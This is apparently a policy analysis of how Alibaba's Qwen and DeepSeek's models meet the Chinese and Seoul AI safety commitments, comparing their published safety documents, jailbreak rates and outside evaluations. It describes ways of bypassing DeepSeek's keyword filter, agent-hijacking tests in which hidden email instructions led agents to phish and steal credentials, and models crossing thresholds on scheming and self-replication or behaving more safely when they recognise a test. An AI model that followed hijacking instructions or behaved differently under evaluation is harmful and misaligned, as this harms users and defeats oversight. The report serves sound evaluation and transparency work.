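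Alibaba is weakest on the requirement to give clear information about a model's limitations. Its governance page covers Qwen as a whole, not the specific limitations of Qwen3.8-Max. Without a model card or technical report at launch, Alibaba would have to show that its release notes or terms of service contained this information. If they didn't, there would be grounds to say it had breached Commitment V. Qwen2's report, which includes an admission about pornography, would have met this requirement better than some documents Alibaba has published since signing.

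Alibaba's other gaps matter for safety but would be failures only under the Seoul commitments.

| Gap | Chinese industry commitments | Seoul commitments, if Alibaba had signed |
|---|---|---|
| No published safety framework or thresholds | No breach | Breach |
| No public statement of when it would halt development | No breach | Breach |
| Nothing on frontier risk for Qwen 3.5 Max | No breach | Hard to reconcile with the transparency clause |
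| No published red-teaming for most releases | Breach only if Alibaba did not do the work | Shortfall in transparency about risk assessment |
| No report or model card for Qwen3.8-Max at launch | Possible breach if no other document gave its limitations | Possible shortfall in reporting limitations |
| No methods or threshold behind the Qwen4-Max reviews | No breach | Shortfall on thresholds and transparency |

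Alibaba released Qwen4-Max twelve days after joining the November 2026 convention on AI agents, which was too soon to expect new tests. The smaller Qwen4 models will give a fair indication of whether the convention changes what Alibaba publishes.

### The releases compared

| Model | Date | Main documents | Public information on safety | Frontier-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | July 2024 (report) | Full report | Rates of harmful answers on four subjects | Nothing |
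| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 (report) | Full report | Training criteria; safety scores for the reward model only | Nothing |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 (report) | Full report | No clear safety results | Apparently nothing |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Release post | No clear safety results | Apparently nothing |
| Qwen3.5 generation | From February 2026 | Release post and model cards; full report for Omni | No frontier-risk tests of Qwen 3.5 Max found by the Future of Life Institute | Nothing, for Qwen 3.5 Max |
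| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Announcement | Controls on the cloud platform | Capability score only, for autonomy and AI research |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Release notes; no report or model card at launch | No clear safety results | Apparently nothing |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Launch announcement | Data filtering, a secure coding score and internal reviews | Testing asserted, for weapons and cyberattacks |

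## DeepSeek's releases since December 2024

DeepSeek, like Alibaba, signed only the Chinese industry commitments, so it never promised to publish a safety framework or test results. It has still published more detailed safety results for R1 than Zhipu or Alibaba has for any of the models discussed above. Those results came almost eight months after R1's release, and they cover content safety and resistance to jailbreaks, not frontier risk. DeepSeek's report on V4, its 2026 flagship, has no section on safety.

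### V3 and the first R1 paper

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, two days after the Chinese pledge appeared. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's design and training but seems to have no section on safety.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 27 days after the pledge. The first version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers the training method, benchmark results and some failed experiments. It has no section on safety either, though two passages touch on it.

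In the first, DeepSeek describes a final stage of reinforcement learning meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. To judge harm, it scored the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer. This is sensible for a reasoning model, since a user can learn something dangerous from the reasoning even if the final answer is a refusal.

The second passage concerns R1's score of 63.7 on a Chinese test of factual knowledge, below V3's 68.0. DeepSeek said that safety training had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that R1 could have scored over 70 without it. DeepSeek did not describe the refused questions, but a general knowledge test is more likely to contain politically sensitive questions than dangerous ones. The revised paper keeps both scores but drops the explanation from the matching discussion of results.

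Neither passage shows how often R1 gave harmful answers. The paper reports a score of 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, but that score, like Qwen2.5's GPQA score, reveals little about weapons risk. The first version therefore belongs in the "nothing" category for every frontier risk.

DeepSeek released seven other models with R1. It trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting, so that model never went through the harmlessness stage. The other six are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output without reinforcement learning. The smallest can run on ordinary computers.

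### The second record of R1

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a new version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with an ethics and safety statement that the January version lacked. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's stronger reasoning makes such plans more practical to carry out. They also warn that users can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

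These are DeepSeek's clearest statements about the dangers of its own model. The remark about reasoning is especially candid because it concerns how much the model could help someone cause harm, the central question in a frontier-risk evaluation, but DeepSeek gives no measurement to support it.

The statement refers readers to a safety report in the supplementary material. DeepSeek also added a long safety report to its original preprint, covering the same subjects: public benchmarks, in-house tests, performance in many languages, and jailbreaks. The January version had none of this, so anyone who reads only the later version could wrongly assume that users had the information when R1 came out.

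The safety report does not show when DeepSeek did most of the testing. DeepSeek took many of the benchmark scores from HELM, Stanford University's public testing platform, in April 2025, three months after release. It may have run some of its in-house tests earlier, but the report gives no dates for them.

The results cover R1 and V3, but not R1-Zero or the six smaller models. They may not hold for R1-0528, an update whose label suggests a date of 28 May 2025, after DeepSeek collected the HELM scores.

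### The filter on DeepSeek's own service

DeepSeek reports many results both with and without what it calls a risk control system, an external filter on its official service. The filter works in two steps:

1. The system compares each user's request with a list of keywords related to safety and ethics.
2. If it finds a match, it sends the request and R1's answer to V3, along with a set of safety standards. V3 judges whether the answer breaks any of them, and the system uses that judgement to decide whether to withdraw the answer.

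DeepSeek published the full instructions it gives V3, which contain eleven standards. One prohibits advice on hacking and on making weapons, drugs and controlled biochemicals. Others cover discrimination, insults, invented personal data, poor medical advice, and compliance with local laws and policies. Another forbids teaching users how to get around network restrictions, a sensitive subject in China that has little to do with frontier risk.

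The first step could miss requests written in ordinary laboratory language, because V3 reviews only conversations that match a keyword. DeepSeek says it designed the keyword list for broad coverage but does not publish it, perhaps because publishing it would help people avoid the keywords.

People who download R1 do not get this filter. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 to build a similar one, and the published instructions would save them work, but someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to follow the advice.

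### Results on public benchmarks

DeepSeek used six public benchmarks. Simple Safety Tests covers subjects such as fraud, child abuse and self-harm, and BBQ measures social bias. The Anthropic Red Team set contains attacks that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench cover a wide range of harmful requests, and XSTest also checks whether a model refuses harmless ones.

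The comparison models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0% on a scale where higher is safer, slightly behind Qwen2.5's 95.3% and ahead of the three American models.

Without the filter, R1's average falls to 85.9%, the lowest in the comparison. DeepSeek gives only one figure for each benchmark except HarmBench, so the whole drop comes from HarmBench, where R1's score falls from 89.3% to 35.0%. The other five scores are weak evidence about how the filter affects R1.

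DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench results to copyright-related requests, such as one for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. Copying lyrics is far less serious than helping with an attack, but DeepSeek publishes no breakdown of the score, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the failures involved copyright.

R1's unfiltered score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the model's reasoning. This suggests that R1 often wrote unsafe content in its reasoning before reaching an acceptable answer. Even if a company hides the reasoning on its own website, someone running the downloaded model can read all of it.

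### In-house tests and jailbreaks

DeepSeek also wrote its own content safety test, which covers 28 subjects in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical issues. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each subject and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek says these classifications agreed with human judgements in more than 95% of the cases it sampled.

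For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with the test questions. The table gives the results for both tests.

| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
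| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The most important result is that, without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreaks and refused hardly anything. V3 did much better, although DeepSeek built both models on the same base. The extra training for reasoning evidently left R1 much easier to manipulate, despite the harmlessness stage.

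The filter cut the unsafe rate under these jailbreaks to 4.3%, mainly by blocking answers, as the service refused 87.3% of the requests. That refusal rate is acceptable for a company running a chatbot, but the figures without the filter are the relevant ones for the open-weight model.

DeepSeek's comparison puts its own unfiltered models at some disadvantage, because its results for other companies' models include any filters those companies use. This makes R1 without a filter look worse as a model, but it is a fair comparison between a model people can download and a commercial service.

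Some of DeepSeek's conclusions are more favourable than its figures. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek describes R1's built-in safety as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. But in the detailed report, it puts both models in a group it calls "relatively unsafe" on the same in-house test. The two models were also comparable only on ordinary questions. With jailbreaks, R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's.

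DeepSeek also claims that R1 handles illegal and criminal subjects exceptionally well. This claim is reasonable for R1 with the filter, which lowers the unsafe rate on those subjects to 6.6%. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model tested.

A further test covered 50 languages, with 9,330 questions. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer, then expressed the total as a percentage. R1 scored 74.2% without the filter, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%, and did not fall below 60% in any language. This is good evidence that R1's safety training does not fail completely in any language, though giving refusals almost as many points as safe answers favours services with strict filters.

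### Frontier risk in the R1 tests

These tests measured whether R1 gave unsafe answers. None was a frontier-risk evaluation, because none measured how much those answers could help someone carry out a serious attack. An explanation of explosives found in any encyclopedia and a workable plan for a biological weapon could each count as one unsafe answer.

Some questions did concern related subjects, such as terrorism and cybercrime. DeepSeek grouped these under illegal behaviour and published a result only for the whole group, which belongs in the content-safety column. A separate result for cybercrime would have counted as a narrow reported test, though each subject had only 40 questions, half of them translations of the other half.

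The report contains no tests for deception, self-replication or resistance to human control. The January version of R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, which made it a less likely source of some of these dangers than later agents. The researchers expected to fix this limitation in the next version.

The jailbreak results make a frontier-risk evaluation more important. Because R1 refuses so few dangerous requests once a user applies a jailbreak, the danger depends mostly on its knowledge of subjects such as pathogens and hacking and its ability to reason about them. Reliable refusals would make that knowledge matter less, at least until someone retrained the model. DeepSeek could have measured these capabilities by giving biologists or security experts an unrestricted version of R1, or by fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

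R1's second record therefore stays in the "nothing" category for frontier risk, even though it contains dozens of safety figures. The researchers' admission about explosives deserves a note beside that category, but it describes what could happen rather than the result of a test.

### The part played by peer review

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the DeepSeek team responded to reviewers' comments by adding details about the training data and the model's safety. It also toned down language that described the model as if it were human.

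Peer review therefore probably prompted at least part of the safety report. The HELM scores date from April 2025, between the first version and publication, which is consistent with this. But the magazine does not specify which tests the reviewers requested, and DeepSeek may already have had some of the in-house results. DeepSeek says it built the in-house test to monitor the overall safety of its model, which suggests a broader purpose than peer review.

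Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told the magazine that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of this process publicly. Disclosure helped in the case of R1. In January 2025 DeepSeek had given outsiders almost no safety results for the model, but after review they had enough detail to challenge the company's conclusions.

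However, peer review did not produce a frontier-risk evaluation. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post about a commentary in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, lists limited safety evaluations among the study's overlooked risks. "Limited" seems unfair to the content-safety work, which covers 50 languages and thousands of jailbreak templates, but it is accurate for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

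### The report of internal frontier-risk tests

In September 2025, the month of the Nature paper, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation of its models. Chang and Hsiao summarised the story for the technology news service DIGITIMES in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The scope and timing of the evaluation were unknown, DeepSeek had not published the results, and attempts to get comment from the company failed.

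The report is plausible. DeepSeek clearly had staff who could design and run safety tests, and by then CAICT had asked signatories for details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets. The Chinese pledge would also allow a company to test for dangerous capabilities without disclosing the results.

It is still weak evidence. Readers do not know who the sources were, which models DeepSeek tested, or what it found. DIGITIMES describes an assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability". Public safety risks could include biological weapons, but social stability is a common concern of Chinese content regulation, and a test of whether a model spreads rumours might qualify. The evaluation may therefore have tested for severe risks or for something much closer to content safety.

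Sarah Sun, who leads the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said Chinese companies avoid publicising risks because regulators and investors may be reluctant to accept a risky model. American companies, she said, publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising.

Fear of bad publicity probably explains some of the silence among Chinese developers, but it fits DeepSeek poorly. In the same month, the company published figures in Nature showing that its best-known model gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak attempts, so that fear cannot be its only reason for withholding frontier-risk results. Results on weapons might be more sensitive, though, or reviewers might not have asked for them.

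DeepSeek does not appear to have published the results since. The press report is not enough to place any DeepSeek model in the "testing asserted" category, because the claim came from unnamed people and not from the company. But it is a reason to avoid saying that DeepSeek never tested for frontier risks.

### V3.1 to V4.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. The company said in a WeChat post, reported by Fortune (2025), that the new model's format suited Chinese-made chips. It later released V3.2. The safety results for V3 and R1 do not carry over to either model, since further training can substantially change how a model responds to harmful requests, as it did with R1.

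DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and made the model generally available in August. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, and V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can process a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, enough for a large collection of documents.

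The contents page lists sections on architecture, computing infrastructure, training and performance, but none on safety. The appendices contain the author list and evaluation details. One heading mentions a "sandbox", which safety researchers use to mean a closed environment for testing dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek lists it under training infrastructure, so finding the word in a search would not be evidence of safety testing.

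In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute found that V4's documentation mentions none of the frontier-risk domains the institute looks for. Its reviewers gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so this finding covers the V4 preview but not the general release or V4.1.

DeepSeek does report how well V4 works as an agent. It says V4-Pro in its strongest mode matches leading open models such as GLM-5.1 on public benchmarks, and that in internal tests it beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approaches Opus 4.5. The company also tested V4 on coding, search and office work. These results show how capable the model is when working alone, so V4 fits the "capability score only" category for autonomy, as GLM-5 does.

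In the report, DeepSeek also estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. A Seoul signatory might use such an estimate to argue that its model was not frontier AI and was therefore exempt, but the Chinese pledge does not give DeepSeek that exemption.

A gap of a few months does little to reduce the risk. If American developers had found that their models of late 2025 could help with a serious attack, a free model with similar abilities in spring 2026 could spread the same help much more widely. V4 also needs less computation and memory than its predecessor. With a million tokens of input, V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text. This lowers the cost of running the model for legitimate users and for people who might misuse it.

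DeepSeek could have repeated its R1 tests on V4 with little difficulty, because it designed the in-house test to be easy to extend and already had the questions, jailbreak templates and grading method. It may have run the tests privately, but leaving the results out of the V4 report would still be a step back in transparency. If it did not run them, there is also a gap in its testing.

### DeepSeek's record under the Chinese pledge

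It is unclear whether DeepSeek has kept Commitment II, which requires red-teaming before release. The jailbreak tests on R1 are a form of red-teaming, but DeepSeek has not shown that it ran them before releasing the model on 20 January 2025. The commitment also applies to updates, so R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 and both V4 releases each required new red-teaming. DeepSeek has not said publicly whether it did this for most of these models, and the press report about internal tests does not settle the question.

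The company can make a better case on open-source safety, which Commitment I covers. It told developers that R1 needs an external filter, explained how its own filter works, and published the instructions. This was useful, and arguably "appropriate", but it would have been more useful in January 2025, when developers around the world were rushing to put R1 into their products.

The second R1 paper also meets much of Commitment V, on informing the public. It warns about jailbreaks and fine-tuning and lists practical limitations, such as R1's tendency to mix languages. A week after R1's release, Singer wrote that as Chinese capabilities grew, so did the risk of a Chinese model causing global harm. At that point, the R1 paper contained no comparable warning.

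The V4 technical report has a section on limitations but none on safety. The omission is not in itself a breach, since DeepSeek may describe the risks in another public document. But someone who downloads V4 and reads the report gets less help in judging the model's safety than a reader of the Nature paper on R1.

The contrast between the two models suggests that outside review influenced DeepSeek's disclosure more than the pledge did. The pledge applied to both, but only R1 is known to have been reviewed by a journal. One case cannot prove this, and DeepSeek may have had commercial reasons to disclose less in 2026.

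### The releases compared

The table does not classify V3.1, V3.2, V4's general release or V4.1, because that would require searching each model's own card, report and release post.

| Release or document | Date | Main document | Public information on safety | Frontier-risk category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Technical report | Content-safety and jailbreak results, but only in the later R1 safety report | Apparently nothing |
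| R1, first version | 20 January 2025 | Preprint | Aims of safety training and one side effect | Nothing |
| R1, Nature version | 17 September 2025 | Journal article with safety report | Six public benchmarks, in-house tests, 50 languages and jailbreaks; warnings about explosives and fine-tuning | Nothing |
| V3.1 and V3.2 | From August 2025 | Separate documents for each model | R1's results do not carry over | Unclassified |
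| V4 preview | April 2026 | Technical report | No safety section | Capability score only for autonomy; otherwise nothing, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| V4 general release and V4.1 | From August 2026 | Separate documents for each release | Outside the period of the institute's review | Unclassified |

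## Safety information published outside the model documents

Chinese developers have also provided safety information through an industry disclosure exercise and regulatory filings, and outside bodies have tested their models. The disclosure exercise counts towards the Chinese pledge, but neither it nor the filings make up for Zhipu's missing safety framework. The outside tests undermine two possible excuses for saying little about frontier risk: that the models were too weak for the pledges to apply, and that there was nothing to report.

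### CAICT's disclosure exercise

In July 2025, 18 companies described how they were carrying out the six Chinese industry commitments. They disclosed 43 examples of their practices, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. The examples cover subjects including safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The AIIA has a website for them.

CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies. The claim that DeepSeek took part comes from a reader's comment on an article, not from CAICT or the company. The pledge had 22 signatories by January 2026, so no more than a handful did not take part. It is reasonable to guess that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all disclosed something.

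The disclosures were probably short. The 43 examples from 18 companies average between two and three per company, whereas one example per company for each commitment would have made 108. However, CAICT calls the examples "typical" practices, so it may have counted only a selection.

Two of the subjects, risk baselines and red-teaming methods, could include frontier risk, but CAICT's summary mentions no test for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The company practices CAICT describes elsewhere in the report are mostly ordinary security work. For example, iFlytek checked its model training platform for flaws that would let an intruder in, and Tencent built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses.

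For deception tests, the report names only foreign organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the British research group Apollo Research. CAICT wrote the report to guide Chinese industry and cites Chinese companies wherever it can, so it would probably have included a Chinese developer's deception test if the July disclosures had contained a good one. This is only indirect evidence, and it does not rule out undisclosed tests.

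Nobody appears to have checked the disclosures. CAICT had planned to follow the July 2025 framework with both disclosure and testing, but in its report six months later, it still described testing as something the industry could do in future to verify the disclosures.

The exercise also predates most of the models compared here. A company's July 2025 description of its red-teaming methods does not show that it used them on GLM-5, Qwen3.8-Max or DeepSeek-V4, which all came out in 2026. There is no sign that CAICT held a second round in 2026 that could have covered those models.

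The exercise still deserves credit under Commitment V, because a signatory that took part disclosed some of its governance measures, even if its technical reports omit them. But the same commitment also requires signatories to describe each model's capabilities and limitations, and a general account of a company's safety team does not do that.

The July disclosure exercise does very little to fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise. Zhipu said in 2026 that it had not published a safety framework, which suggests that it did not regard any July disclosure as one.

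### What developers file with regulators

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services have required companies to complete a safety assessment and a filing before they launch a generative AI service to the public in China, if the service could influence public opinion, as chatbots could. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all offer chatbots.

The developer gives the regulator its own assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The national standard on generative AI security sets the pass marks. In one test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the developer's question bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse.

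These are demanding content-safety tests. The standard's 31 risks fall into five groups: breaches of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services. The China Media Project notes that the standard also requires developers to filter their training data. This could remove some dangerous technical material, but its main purpose is to control a model's output.

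None of them measures how much a model could help someone cause severe harm. They also examine the service the public will use, including its filters, which made a large difference in DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests of R1. A filing for DeepSeek's chatbot is therefore weak evidence about the model people download.

Developers have further duties after launch. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), providers that find illegal content or misuse must promptly stop it, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Separate rules from January 2023 require deepfake services to remove harmful content, keep records and report to the Cyberspace Administration of China. If Zhipu noticed someone using its chatbot to write malicious software, it would have to tell the authorities, but it would not have to assess before release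 how good the model was at writing such software.

The regulator does enforce these rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against unfiled models and weak filtering, among other problems, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The official notice in the digest also credits individual companies:

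| Company | Measure |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Better matching of digital fingerprints and blocking of keywords |
| Zhipu | A model that reviews content in several formats |
| DeepSeek | Algorithms that detect anomalies when it collects and prepares data |
| MiniMax | Detecting and blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software |

Of the four measures, MiniMax's is the closest to frontier risk because it targets people who want to use the model for cybercrime. It is a safeguard, though, and the notice reports no test of the model's ability to write software for cybercrime. The measures credited to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek concern content and data. None of the four appears in the technical reports.

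### Newer Chinese rules

The Future of Life Institute found that China had no binding national rule on assessing frontier risk, and recent documents do not seem to have changed that. The most relevant is still the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) lists some of the framework's suggestions, such as being able to return a model to an earlier version and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities. The framework also calls for stronger industry self-regulation, which in practice means pledges like the AIIA's.

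CAICT mentions two further drafts, one from August 2025 on ethics reviews of AI research and one from January 2026 on AI companions and similar services. The final version of the second took effect in July 2026. Merits & Tree reports in its digest that China's planning agency has called for faster work on an AI law, which could eventually cover frontier risk.

Chinese officials and experts know about the problem. At the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Concordia AI reported in AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. But in a later issue, Concordia AI judged that experts, not senior political leaders, were mainly driving discussion of frontier risk at another major Chinese technology conference. In practice, companies also find it hard to calculate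 the probability of events such as the use of AI in a biological weapon, according to CAICT's report.

Despite that difficulty, a developer can run useful tests without estimating a probability. It can measure whether a model helps novices complete a laboratory task or finds flaws in real software, and set a limit that the result should not exceed.

### Why a confidential filing is not enough for Seoul

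This question applies only to Zhipu, the only one of the three developers that signed the Seoul commitments. Under Clause VII, it may withhold sensitive details from the public but should share more with trusted actors such as its home government.

If, for example, Zhipu found that GLM-5 could explain a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus, it could satisfy the part of the clause on sharing with governments by giving them the details confidentially. The public would still be entitled to know that Zhipu had tested for biological risk, what limit it had set, and whether the model had stayed below it.

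An ordinary filing does not even satisfy the part on governments, because it contains content-safety test results and not frontier-risk results. Zhipu would need to add the frontier-risk results or send them separately. It has told the Future of Life Institute that it would notify only a regulator of an unacceptable risk, so it may have a channel for this, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever used it.

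Similarly, a document that only a regulator can read does not meet Commitment V of the Chinese pledge, which asks companies to inform the public of potential risks. But if the regulator or the company later published the relevant part, the filing could help the company show that it had tested a model before release, as Commitment II requires.

The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba each a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one, and says these grades largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment. DeepSeek, which operates under the same national rules, received an F. For current harms, a domain that includes benchmarks of everyday safety, Zhipu and Alibaba each received a C-, above Meta's D-. All three Chinese developers received an F for risk assessment. One would expect this pattern from rules that focus on content, although the current harms domain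 also covers privacy and military use.

### What outside testers found

Outsiders have run some of the tests that the developers have not published. Three sets of results, from China, the United States and Britain, are relevant to the models discussed here.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risk and an analysis of existing models, both released in July 2025. The analysis covered models from Chinese and foreign developers, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. Elmgren and colleagues describe the work as a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation and note that the laboratory used testing software developed by the UK AI Security Institute.

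The framework sets two limits for each risk. A "yellow line" is an early warning, beyond which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control how it deploys the model. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, beyond which it should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line, but the results for the yellow lines varied:

| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
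| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models stayed below it, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Deception and scheming | Most models stayed below it, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed it |

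The last result means only that the tests were not good enough to show that the models were safe. The researchers said a firmer conclusion would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen. A developer could do some of that work more easily than an outsider, since it knows what its model learned in training.

The American results cover only DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 in September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks and compared the models with American ones, including GPT-5. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

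CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

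DeepSeek also found, in its own tests with different questions and jailbreaks, that most jailbreaks worked on the original R1 without a filter. This agreement makes political bias an unlikely explanation for CAISI's main finding, even though CAISI is a US government body with an obvious interest in finding fault with Chinese models and its announcement also promoted American AI.

The jailbreak and hijacking tests measure how easily people can misuse a model, while the cyber tasks are better evidence of how much damage it could do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran newer cyber tests on DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It found that the two models performed about as well as the best models of four to seven months earlier.

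Concordia AI launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. Its newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reported in a headline that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The headline does not name the models or the threshold, so it is not evidence against Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek in particular.

CAICT also tests models, using a main benchmark of more than a million items. Its report describes a separate set of over 15,000 items for coding models, in nine programming languages. Testers combine code from real open-source projects with malicious instructions and 13 methods of attack. This is closer to a test of cyber misuse than anything in the regulatory filings. The report gives no scores for GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek. A coding score would be especially useful for GLM, which Zhipu sells largely to programmers.

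### Whether the models count as frontier AI

The UK result is Zhipu's best argument that the Seoul commitments do not apply, because a model four months behind does not match the most advanced ones. DeepSeek estimates a similar gap for V4-Pro in reasoning, which makes the size of the gap more believable. The argument does not help DeepSeek or Alibaba, because the Chinese pledge is not limited to frontier AI.

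Zhipu can hardly argue that GLM-5 is too far behind the best American models to need an assessment while telling customers that it matches them. The UK study tested GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, so it does not show that GLM-5 or GLM-5.2 was behind in biology or persuasion.

The argument also depends on testing, because Zhipu can only know that a model lacks the most dangerous capabilities if someone has measured them. Clause I calls for developers to do this before deployment. A company that relied on the exemption would at least need to publish the comparison that supported it. The UK study cannot serve as Zhipu's comparison for earlier models, since the results came out months after GLM-5 and a year after GLM-4.5.

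Under a strict reading, a developer that always stayed six months behind the leaders would also eventually release models with every dangerous capability the leaders had developed, without ever having to assess them. The governments and companies in Seoul are unlikely to have intended this, although the text does not rule it out.

Trailing the leading models by a few months offers less protection when the weights are open. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50. If open-weight models continue to follow the leaders by four to seven months, anyone might be able to download a model with similar capabilities within a year. The lag may be longer for Mythos's capabilities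 than for ordinary improvements, but a developer would need to test its own model for them, because it could not recall the weights after release.

Even a successful argument would not excuse Zhipu from publishing a safety framework. If it believed its models were not yet at the frontier, it could say so in the framework and explain what result would change its mind.

### Whether there was anything to report

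A developer might instead say that it tested for severe risks, found none and saw no reason to publish. This is plausible for some risks. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory found that no model it tested had reached the early warning level for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek or Alibaba might have found the same.

The laboratory did, however, publish this negative result. Users of an open-weight model benefit from knowing that someone looked for a dangerous capability and did not find it, particularly if they can see how hard the testers tried. A record of low scores also makes it possible to notice when a later model does much better. For example, GLM's score on the CyberGym benchmark nearly doubled between two releases.

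Most of the models in the Shanghai analysis crossed the early warning line for persuasion, and the researchers could not clear most of them on biological and chemical weapons. CAICT cites research in which reasoning models of 32 to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely when they recognised a test. The largest has as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1, though CAICT does not name the model. A developer has more reason to explain how it ran its safety tests if its model can behave differently during them.

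Researchers were able to obtain results worth publishing, though these do not show that GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek models pose an intolerable risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory used freely available British software, and had a Chinese framework with thresholds ready by the month Zhipu released GLM-4.5. After that, a developer could have published similar results without having to invent a method.

### Why outside tests do not settle the matter

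These studies do not count as the developers' own disclosures. Clause I of the Seoul commitments asks companies to consider outside evaluations, so Zhipu could cite the UK result in its own assessment of GLM-5.2. But the UK institute cannot set Zhipu's limits for it, so Zhipu would still have to say what level of cyber capability it would not accept and whether the model had reached it.

Both pledges call for testing before release, but the outside results came later. People outside DeepSeek had been using the preview of V4 since April 2026, about three months before the UK study. CAISI published its results for R1-0528 about four months after the date in the model's name. Results at that stage can warn users, but the developer can no longer use them to decide whether to release the weights.

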